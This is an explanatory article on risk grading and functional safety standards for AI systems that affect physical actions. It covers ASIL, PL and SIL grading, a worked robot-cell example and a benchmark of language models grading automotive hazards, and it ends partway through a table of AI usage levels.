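# Risk Classification, Failure Documentation, Output Testing and Incident Reporting for AI Systems That Affect Physical Actions

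## How an AI output can cause physical harm, and which standards apply

An AI system affects physical actions when its outputs lead to movement, medical treatment or some other change in the physical world. For example, a driving system steers a car, and a diagnostic tool suggests a dose that a doctor then injects. Together, safety standards and laws require the organisations that build and use such systems to grade the risk, document how the system can fail, test its outputs near the point where they become unsafe, and report harm. Most of the methods come from functional safety, an engineering discipline older than machine learning. It deals with the part of safety that depends on control systems and protective devices working correctly, such as the switch that cuts the power when someone opens a machine's door.

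In a hypothetical factory cell, a robot arm works in an area that people also need to enter. A machine-learning model detects people in camera images of the area and makes the arm slow or stop. People enter 20 times per eight-hour shift and stay for three minutes each time. If the visits do not overlap, someone is in the cell for 60 minutes, or one eighth of the shift. The arm stops 0.5 seconds after a person comes into view. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the model takes another half second to detect the person, the distance doubles to 1.6 metres, and this can happen without any part of the cell breaking.

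### Basic terms

Engineers use several everyday safety words in a narrow sense. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, takes most of its safety definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Harm means injury to people, such as a wrist broken by the arm, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm, so the moving arm is a hazard even when nobody gets hurt.

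Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. An engineer needs a grading method to compare, for example, a bruise every month with a crushed hand once in a century. ISO/IEC also give a second definition from general risk management, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive. They do not use it for functional safety, where only harm counts.

A safety function, such as the cell's automatic stop, is meant to prevent or limit harm. It brings the equipment to a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without unacceptable risk. For the arm, that condition is standstill, which is a worse fallback for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that reduces risk when a vehicle cannot complete its trip, and treats it as the counterpart of the safe state.

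A failure mode is a specific way a part can fail to do what is needed, such as the camera model missing a person in view. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that usage of the related terms "error", "fault" and "failure" varies between standards. She defines an error as a wrong state of the system or a human action that gives a wrong result, a fault as the form an error takes in the software, and a failure as the system's inability to perform a required function, or to perform it within specified limits.

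### Three routes from output to action

An AI output is only data, such as a label or a number, until a machine or a person acts on it. In the direct route, the AI controls the machine. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes this route in a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Software cleans up the camera image, then draws boxes around the objects in it and labels each box. The results go into a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to choose an action for the actuators to carry out. A wrong label or position can leave a sign out of the database, add one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. Any of these errors may create a hazard.

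The steps in between compensate for some errors. The camera supplies many frames of the same sign, as Hawkins notes, so the decision component has several chances to register it. This helps with an occasional bad frame, but much less when the cause persists, such as a branch that hides half the sign in every frame. The illustrative robot cell also follows the direct route. The model's output goes straight to the arm's controller, and no other device stops the arm if the model misses a person.

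In the guarded route, the AI's command first passes through a conventional safeguard, which is hardware or fixed-rule software that can block or limit it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one such design, FAME, in which engineers turn formal specifications into a monitor that keeps the AI's output inside a preset safe range, whatever the AI's internal state. Engineers can verify the monitor by established methods without understanding the model. A safeguard can also check the model's input. In Hawkins's car, the software that prepares the images can reject one that is too dark or too noisy, which can trigger a safe state.

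A guard protects only against dangers that its rules can express. In the robot cell, a limit on the arm's speed is easy to specify and check. A rule that stops the arm whenever a person is present is harder, because something has to detect the person, which was the model's task. The guard would need its own sensor, such as a light curtain (a row of beams that trips a switch when a body interrupts it).

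In the advisory route, the AI advises a person, who then acts. For example, a plant operator reads a recommended setting and turns the valve. Functional safety standards give little guidance on this route. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British consultation text for the next edition of IEC 61508, allows that a person can form part of a safety-related system but does not treat human factors in detail. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a similar gap. It lists three steps of risk reduction in order of priority: inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. However, it addresses AI only in the second step. Advice to an operator arguably belongs in the third, so a hospital or plant that buys an advisory system will find less help in these documents than a robot maker will.

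### Why a model can be dangerous with no fault present

The older standards developed around two kinds of failure. According to ISO/IEC, when engineers built safety functions from hardware alone, they concentrated on random hardware failures, such as a relay sticking or a sensor burning out. These failures have measurable rates, and a spare part or a self-test helps. As software took over, attention moved to systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake. A spare copy does not help because it contains the same mistake, which can only be removed by changing the design or the process.

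An engineer who asks whether a part is broken or was built wrongly assumes that the description of what the part should do is sound. ISO says that the ISO 26262 series, its functional safety standard for road vehicles, "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with departures from it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls ISO 26262 "fault-oriented" for the same reason.

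A trained model gets its behaviour mostly from data. Suppose a worker in the illustrative cell crouches behind a pallet in a posture that rarely appears in the training images. The model outputs "no person", and the arm keeps moving. An inspector would find no broken part or bad code, because the camera and processor work and the program runs the model as trained.

This is an output insufficiency, meaning an AI output that is not good enough for safety even though nothing is broken. In ISO's causal chain, a condition in the surroundings activates a weakness in a component's specification or technical capability. The resulting output insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The weakness is the low accuracy of the perception software, and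 the condition that activates it is whatever feature of the sign and that stretch of road led to the mistake.

An output insufficiency can be dangerous on its own or only in combination with another. ISO describes a highway assistant that steers while the driver supervises, with a second camera to check that the driver is paying attention. In this example, harm occurs only if one condition makes the steering system choose a wrong path, another makes the attention camera miss an inattentive driver, and the driver is inattentive at that moment. This can happen even if neither system has a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term.

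These failures could also be classed as systematic failures. A gap in the training data has a cause, and better data may remove it, which fits the existing definition quite well. ISO concedes this but justifies the separate category by its remedies, which differ from those in ISO 26262. That justification seems right. With an ordinary bug, an engineer can compare the code with the specification. There is no complete specification of what a person looks like, so engineers testing a model that detects people have to look for failures across real-world conditions such as lighting, posture, clothing and clutter.

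Where science already explains how a function's inputs relate to its outputs, according to ISO/IEC, the model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and engineers can show that it meets functional safety requirements. This is hard to show where no such theory exists. Further training on newly observed cases can make a model worse at handling rare but real cases, because common cases gain weight. A model that keeps learning in use also drifts from the behaviour its developers tested. ISO/IEC add that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

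The line between a fault and an insufficiency is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies the ways a vehicle's outward-facing sensors go wrong. A light detector that loses sensitivity is a random hardware failure, and crashing firmware is a systematic one. Airborne particles that scatter the signal expose a performance limit, which is an insufficiency rather than a fault. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls into both categories, and a calibration that drifts with age may fall into either, depending on the analysis. If a company assigns faults to one team and insufficiencies to another, both teams could easily miss such cases.

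Khlaaf and ISO/IEC disagree about how many of the older safety techniques still apply. Khlaaf argues that techniques that assume parts fail at random are unsuitable for machine learning, because counting random failures does not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. She includes FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), a table that lists each failure mode with its cause, effect, detection and remedy. ISO/IEC, however, keep a version of FMEA for offline model training.

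Vehicle makers use an early hazard analysis to assign integrity levels, which grade how reliable a safety function must be. Parts for which the analysis sets no such requirement have traditionally escaped rigorous safety evaluation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI components in this group can still contribute to hazards. This follows from ISO's causal chain, in which a poor output from a minor component can combine with others.

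### The documents and their legal force

Eight documents cover most of this ground, and only one of them is law.

| Document | Subject | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | Voluntary |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Voluntary |
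| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine control systems | Voluntary, with a special status under EU machinery law |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Voluntary, information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Three-part successor to TR 5469 | Voluntary; Part 3 in draft in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary, due for revision |
| EU AI Act | AI systems sold or used in the EU | Binding |

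For the example robot cell, ISO 13849 is the natural starting point for the automatic stop, and TR 5469 offers guidance on the model inside it. IEC 61508 underlies both. Committees use it as the base for industry-specific standards, and engineers apply it directly in industries that have none.

The three vehicle standards cover different causes of harm. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, addresses malfunctions of an AI system through adapted clauses of ISO 26262, and insufficiencies through an extension of ISO 21448. PAS 8800 also covers AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. It relies on the other standards for hazard analysis. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to a model that estimates a battery's charge. The system has no complex sensors,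 so its developers needed ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO 26262 also covers conventional pre-processing steps, even those inside an AI system.

Several of these texts are about to change. The current IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In the consultation text that BSI posted, the new edition applies on its own only to AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, and it applies to a second, harder class of AI only together with TS 22440.

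The progress of TS 22440 therefore matters. AI and functional safety specialists are writing it jointly, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2. Part 2 gives guidance, while Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The new general standard will therefore rely, for some AI, on a series with at least one part unfinished this year. ISO has also begun to replace PAS 8800, registering *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on 7 October 2026 as the first part of a full International Standard.

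The AI Act binds companies directly in every EU country, but its heaviest duties apply only to systems that meet its high-risk test. The other seven documents are not legally binding by themselves. TR 5469 is the weakest of them because, as the certification firm Nemko points out, a company cannot obtain a certificate of compliance with it.

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force, in the EU usually through harmonisation. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write or adopt a standard that fits a particular law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that it meets those requirements. ISO 13849 is harmonised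 under EU machinery law.

The Commission's request for standards under the AI Act is M/593, and work on it has been slow. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, to speed it up, the board in charge of the technical work agreed in October 2025 that drafts with a positive vote at public enquiry could be published without the usual formal vote. This saves time but gives national bodies one fewer chance to object.

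A standard can also come to apply through vehicle approval. In many countries, an authority must approve a new model against UN regulations before the maker can sell it. BSI (2022) described ISO 21448 as "potentially being cited" in those regulations as a means of compliance. This is weak evidence that the regulations went on to cite it, because the wording is cautious and BSI sells the standard.

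Commercial pressure can lead manufacturers to follow a standard even when no law requires it. The EU has not harmonised IEC 61508 under any directive, yet manufacturers use it widely, and the consultancy Gofore (2025) notes that outside assessors such as Germany's TÜV organisations frequently examine products against functional safety standards. A buyer can require such an assessment by contract, and after an accident a court may use the same standard to judge what a careful manufacturer would have done.

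## Grading a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability

Before engineers design a safety function, they decide how reliable it has to be by judging how bad the harm would be, how often people are where it could happen, and whether those people could still avoid it. They then use a fixed table or chart to convert these judgements into an integrity level. Car makers use ASIL (automotive safety integrity level), machine builders often use PL (performance level), and IEC 61508 uses SIL (safety integrity level).

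### ASIL for road vehicles

In ISO 26262 the grading step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation, for example unwanted acceleration with a pedestrian ahead, and give the pair three ratings. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, set out the classes:

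| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
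| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

If any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL. Otherwise, ISO 26262 assigns the grade from a table of 36 combinations, and adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM ("quality management"), meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Suppose the unwanted acceleration could kill the pedestrian (S3), the situation comes up on almost every drive (E4), and 95% of drivers would brake in time (C2). The total is 9, so the grade is ASIL C. Only one of the 36 combinations leads to ASIL D, and half of them lead to QM.

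Adding the class numbers works because the scales are roughly logarithmic, as Krisper (2021) describes them in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. At C1, at most one person in 100 fails to avoid the harm, and at C2, up to one in ten. If each step represents a factor of about ten, adding the numbers is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Krisper objects that the classes are only ranks, and that arithmetic on ranks has no defined meaning. The objection is fair for severity, because nobody has established that a death is ten times as bad as a severe injury.

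Engineers can base some of the ratings on data. To rate the severity of a collision, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) recommends using crash statistics to estimate the range of injuries from the type of collision and the change in speed. For exposure, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) suggests using the tables of common driving situations published by the German car industry association VDA. Controllability depends much more on judgement, because engineers have to predict how ordinary drivers would react to a failure that most of them have never experienced.

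### PL for machines

ISO 13849 has a simpler scheme with two choices per question. S1 is a reversible injury and S2 an irreversible one, including death. F1 means that people are rarely or briefly exposed, F2 that they are often or long exposed. P1 means that a person can avoid the harm under certain conditions, P2 that this is scarcely possible. The reference page *ISO 13849-1:2023* lists the eight outcomes, from PL a (lowest) to PL e (highest):

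| Severity and exposure | P1, avoidance possible | P2, avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1 | PL a | PL b |
| S1, F2 | PL b | PL c |
| S2, F1 | PL c | PL d |
| S2, F2 | PL d | PL e |

In other words, S2 raises the result by two levels, while F2 and P2 raise it by one level each.

In the illustrative robot cell, the arm can crush a hand or a skull, so the severity is S2. TechOverflow's *ISO 13849* (2026), an engineering blog post, cites the exposure thresholds in the current (2023) edition of the standard. F2 applies if a person meets the hazard more than once every 15 minutes, or if exposure takes up more than one twentieth of the machine's operating time in a shift, which is 24 minutes out of eight hours. Twenty visits of three minutes make 60 minutes, or 12.5% of the shift, so the cell gets F2. The visits average only one every 24 minutes, so their frequency alone would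 not have led to F2.

The 2023 edition gives more guidance on the third question than its predecessor. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists five factors for engineers to consider. Any one of three is enough for P2: the hazardous situation arises too fast, the person has no room to get away, or the person cannot perceive the danger. The other two, untrained users and complicated operation, lead to P2 only in combination with other unfavourable factors. A fast arm in a cramped cell meets at least one of the first three conditions, so it is graded P2. Combined with S2 and F2, this gives PL e.

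If the workers shorten each visit to one minute, the total falls to 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. Exposure drops to F1 and the grade to PL d. The limit is 24 minutes, or 72 seconds per visit, so one worker who spends five extra minutes freeing a jammed part would raise exposure back to F2. According to TechOverflow, an engineer without reliable figures should choose F2.

Two other rules can change the result. The engineer may lower the grade by one level if the hazardous event is improbable, but the 2023 edition requires a documented justification and, as DGUV notes, no longer explains how to estimate that probability. Lowering the grade isn't justified for this cell, because the arm moves through the space that people enter on every visit. A standard for a particular type of machine can also specify the PL directly, which replaces this calculation. For a real cell, the engineer would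 look first at ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.

### SIL in IEC 61508

SIL is the scale most directly linked to failure rates. For a function that must act continuously or more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts less often, such as a relief system in a chemical plant, the standard limits the probability that the function fails when it is needed.

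| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) | PL with the same hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | b and c |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |

PL a covers the range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is below SIL 1. PL b and PL c divide the SIL 1 range at 3 × 10⁻⁶. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous operation. In practice, this means that out of 1,100 machines running around the clock, about one would fail dangerously each year.

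An engineer can derive a SIL from how much the function must reduce risk. Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the owner tolerates one burst in 2,000 years. The protective function can then fail in at most one of 200 demands, so its probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 instead merges risk reduction and integrity into the determination of the ASIL. A car engineer therefore gets a grade without ever writing down how much risk is acceptable.

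### What a higher grade requires

A higher grade lowers the permitted rate of random hardware failures. Moving the robot cell's stop function from PL d to PL e cuts the upper limit to a tenth. ISO 26262 has similar hardware targets, with a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C.

The hazard's grade also affects the design. Under ISO 13849, a function with a single channel, meaning one path from sensor to motor, cannot reach PL e, however good its parts are. It needs a second channel that still works when the first fails. The illustrative cell has one model and no other device to stop the arm, so its structure alone rules out PL e.

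Developers also have to use more methods, and more demanding ones, at higher ASILs. Khastgir and colleagues reproduce a table of methods for testing software units from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Testing against the requirements is "highly recommended" at every ASIL. Comparing the behaviour of the design model with that of the finished code goes from "recommended" to "highly recommended" at ASIL C, and deliberately injecting faults does so at ASIL D.

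Finally, at higher levels, the people who check the work must be more independent of those who did it. Under IEC 61508, an independent person can assess a SIL 1 function, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the development team in management, resources and authority to release the product.

The standards require development methods and checks for software instead of a failure rate because software does not wear out. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The error occurs whenever the timing is right. A measured failure rate would mostly reflect how often the program's surroundings produce that timing, and it would change if the program moved to another machine. Demonstrating a rate such as 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would also take an impractical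 number of hours of testing. The standards are therefore based on the assumption that more rigorous development leaves fewer dangerous mistakes. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate the failure rate that a particular set of reviews and tests will produce.

A trained model complicates this, because developers can measure how often it errs on a set of images. Suppose the cell's model fails to detect one entering person in 1,000. At 2.5 entries per hour, it misses one person every 400 hours, or every 50 shifts. The limit for PL e is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or one miss in 25 million entries. This comparison shows only the order of magnitude, because ISO 13849 applies its rate to component failures, not to misses by a working model. It still suggests that a 99.9% detection rate is far from what PL e implies.

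ISO 13849 does little to close that gap. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a slide deck by the consultant Doug Nix, quotes the opening of the standard's software clause, which permits AI in safety-related control systems but adds no requirements for it. Nix also finds no requirements for validating such systems. The robot builder can therefore use the standard to work out that the stop function needs PL e, but it doesn't explain how to develop the model to that level.

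### How consistently people and models grade

The grade has large financial consequences. According to Krisper, moving a borderline case from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort. Khastgir and colleagues say the industry always leans towards lower grades to save costs, which they consider a source of inconsistent ratings.

They also tested how closely experts agree. Twelve people with experience in automotive functional safety formed three groups of four and graded two events involving a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked unintentionally. They did this over four rounds, with some members switching groups after the first and third. In the first round, the three groups gave three different grades for each event, and those for the collision ranged from ASIL A to ASIL C. In the second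 round, two groups graded the collision ASIL C, which carries the second-strictest set of requirements, and the third graded it QM, which carries none.

Before the third round, the researchers gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability, based on speed, distance and time to collision. They expected the grades to converge, but the groups again gave three different grades for each event. In the fourth round, all three groups agreed on ASIL A for the unintended braking but still disagreed about the pedestrian event. Some of the rules may have added to the confusion. For a pod with strong brakes, less than six metres and less than one second from an obstacle, the rules assigned C2 below 11 km/h but C1, which means easier to control, between 11 and 16 km/h. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they thought everybody would choose E4, but for the pedestrian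 event exposure varied more than the other two ratings.

With only three groups and two events, the experiment is too small to show how often experts disagree in general. The pod was also a hard case, since the participants had to apply a standard for cars with drivers to a driverless vehicle. Even so, specialists using the same table on the same description differed by up to three grades.

Researchers have now tested language models on the same task at a larger scale. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial HARA projects, all concerning one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, in different driving situations. Two safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague resolved the rest. That figure looks much better than the pod experiment's result, but the engineers were checking existing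 answers, which makes agreement easier than grading from scratch.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model receives a situation (road, weather, speeds, positions) and describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it rates severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL, and writes a safety goal. It also estimates the time between a fault and the hazardous event. Nine models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked on 1,000 test cases. Each saw three solved examples per case, and in a second run had to write out its reasoning before answering, which makes 18 combinations of model and prompt.

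Wu and colleagues score the ratings with macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all classes, so rare grades count as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few simple rules, such as assigning S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and E4 for city streets and highways in good weather.

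| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Combinations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The models did worst on controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing down from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1 because the driver had room to react, which gave ASIL B. The model's severity and exposure ratings matched theirs, but it rated controllability C3, which raised the result to ASIL D.

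That error would only waste money, but grading a hazard too low removes protection. Across all nine models, 14.9% of the cases that experts graded ASIL A, B or C came out as QM. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the share rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest grade in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Written reasoning did improve the models' estimates of the available time, so it seems to help more with calculation than with classification.

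Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring and documenting hazards than to grading them. Their results only partly support using the models for exploration and documentation. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score on the causal chain leading to the accident was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models often left out the slope of the road or the distance to the next car, which controllability depends on.

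Low scores do not prove that the models reason badly about risk, because the expert grades partly reflect habits of the companies involved, and three examples may be too few for a model to learn them. All nine models also already have successors. The rise in false QM grades is more serious, because a hazard graded QM leaves the ISO 26262 process.

### Controllability when nobody is driving

Engineers choose a controllability class by estimating how many drivers would avoid the harm. A robotaxi has no driver, so they usually assume the worst class, C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* finds that the rating generally rises to C3 from level 3 upwards on the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5. The person on board may be blind, for example, or may never have learned to drive.

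This rule is cautious, but it makes the rating less informative because every hazard gets C3, whether the vehicle has a second computer that can bring it safely to the roadside or no backup at all. Any potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation is therefore rated ASIL D.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with two measurable properties. Transferability (T) is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state in the time available, without creating new hazards. Predictability (P, unrelated to the P in ISO 13849) is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's next move before they have to commit to their own.

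Both have four classes, with 0 the best and 3 the worst. At T0, a fully redundant system takes over without interruption. At T1 the fallback is reliable but limited, at T2 it works only under some conditions and may just stop the vehicle in its lane, and at T3 the vehicle has no usable fallback. Engineers would establish the class by injecting faults and recording how often and how fast the fallback succeeds. They would also compare the intended class with the class tests support in a given situation. A vehicle that can pull over might be designed for T1 but reach only T2 on a road with a blocked shoulder.

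Predictability has four components: whether the vehicle moves as people expect in that situation, how early its intention becomes clear, whether its signals match its movements, and how often it brakes or swerves without a visible reason. The worst component determines the class. For the second component, Shinde and colleagues calculate a score from the manoeuvres an observer still considers possible. It is 0 if all of them seem equally likely and 1 if only one remains. The intention must also become clear early enough for a pedestrian to react.

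The two classes combine into a "unified controllability" class:

C_u = min(3, T + Δ_P)

The penalty Δ_P is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A vehicle with a reliable but limited fallback (T1) and somewhat confusing behaviour (P2) gets 1 + 1 = 2, or C2. For a potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation, the ASIL table would then give ASIL C, compared with ASIL D under the cautious rule.

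Engineers who lower the grade in this way could count the same fallback twice. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate the system without its internal safety mechanisms, and a fallback computer looks very much like such a mechanism. If crediting the fallback lowers the ASIL, the company can build the fallback less rigorously, and it may then be less reliable than the grading assumed. Shinde and colleagues recognise this problem and say that engineers who credit a fallback in the grading may not credit it again as a measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL, unless its availability is part of the system's definition and is justified under the assumptions about the hazardous event.

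They also state that C_u supplements the official rating and must not relax the ASIL. Elsewhere they write that it informs the choice of controllability class and that good values go with lower ASILs. Both statements can hold only if someone else decides how much weight C_u gets, and they do not say who. Several of the authors work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that develops driverless trucks and would benefit from lower grades.

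Shinde and colleagues call the additive formula an illustration and mention alternatives, one of which takes the worse of the two classes. That alternative gives a different result in four of the 16 combinations. It is stricter in three, all with a perfect fallback, but more lenient at T2 and P2, where it gives C2 instead of C3. Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ranks also applies to the additive formula, since nobody has shown that two steps of predictability equal two steps of fallback quality.

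Part of the proposal may also be unnecessary. Shinde and colleagues quote a definition of controllability that mentions only the driver's reactions, but the 2011 text that Khastgir and colleagues quote also includes "other persons potentially at risk". That wording would already cover a pedestrian who jumps aside, so engineers could account for predictability within the existing rating. Only transferability would be new.

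The measurements are worth adopting even if the formula is not. For now, it seems better to keep C3 for vehicles without a driver and to treat fallback performance as a requirement that follows from the ASIL. This costs more, but it prevents overestimating the fallback's performance from lowering the standard for the fallback's own development.

### Whether low exposure can hide a catastrophic hazard

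Low exposure lowers a hazard's grade. In the ASIL table, a fatal hazard that people can hardly control gets ASIL D in an everyday situation, but only ASIL A if most drivers meet the situation less than once a year. If 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, the same rare hazard gets QM. A company that follows the table correctly could therefore leave a deadly failure outside ISO 26262.

The discount also depends on choices that are easy to dispute. Krisper considers exposure the most ambiguous of the three ratings, because engineers may count either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. Switching from one to the other can change the class completely. Ratings based on frequency alone can also be ambiguous. E2 means "a few times a year" and E3 means "once a month or more often", so it is unclear which rating applies to a situation that occurs six times a year.

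The argument for discounting rare situations is that it keeps the overall risk constant. *STEAM & MoSAFE* multiplies the probability of being in a dangerous situation by the probability that the system behaves hazardously there. Suppose a company accepts one hazardous event in ten million hours. If the situation is always present, the system may fail once in ten million hours. If it occurs only 1% of the time, the system may fail once per 100,000 hours spent in it, and the total risk is the same. Without the discount, engineers would have to spend as much effort on a rare snowdrift as on daily braking, and would probably spend less on braking as a result.

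Multiplying the probability of a situation by the probability of failure in it is sound if both are known. With a trained model, the probability of failure is often unknown where it matters most, because situations that drivers rarely meet are usually also rare in the training data. Low exposure and a high failure rate then go together. Krisper warns that such negative correlations between rating factors can make the final ranking worse than a random one. The ASIL table makes the problem worse because it requires less rigour when exposure is low.

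Fleet size also matters. A situation that each driver meets once in ten years qualifies for E1, but in a fleet of one million cars it occurs about 100,000 times a year. A random hardware fault would coincide with only a few of these occurrences, whereas a weakness in a model that all the cars share could cause the same error in all of them.

ISO 13849 limits the reduction for low exposure more tightly, to one level. A hazard that could cause irreversible injury never rates below PL c on the risk graph. TechOverflow stresses that the exposure thresholds also apply to each shift separately. If technicians enter the robot cell for one hour on only one day a month, they are exposed for about 0.6% of the time averaged over 20 shifts. The cell still gets F2 because their exposure during that one shift exceeds 24 minutes.

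For cars, ISO 21448 partly closes the gap. It requires further examination of any hazard whose severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation is. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed the hazard of a driving feature switching on by mistake, where the feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Their HARA gave QM, which they explain by the driver's continuing responsibility for the car. But their ISO 21448 analysis rated the hazard S2 and C2, so they had to assess the remaining risk and, assuming it was too high, add requirements. In the ASIL table, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is E1 or E2.

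Lowering a hazard's grade because the driving situation is rare is therefore reasonable for hardware whose failures don't depend on that situation. For a trained model, a careful engineer would lower the grade only after measuring how the model performs in the rare situation, and would otherwise grade the hazard as if that situation occurred on every drive.

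## Grading how much the AI contributes to safety

An integrity level such as PL e depends on the hazard, so it is the same whether a relay or a neural network stops the robot arm. Standards for AI therefore also grade how much safety depends on the AI. A model that controls when the arm stops needs far more evidence than one that counts visitors to the cell, although both monitor the same dangerous machine.

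### Usage levels

In TR 5469, ISO/IEC give an example of a classification scheme with two parts. The usage level describes the AI's role, and the technology class describes whether engineers have methods to show that the AI is safe enough. There are six usage levels, and the right-hand column applies them to the illustrative robot cell:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
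| A1 | Works inside a safety-relevant system and can make decisions automatically | The camera model stops the arm |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-relevant system but cannot make decisions automatically | A model reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes code for the automatic stop |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes code for the lens report |
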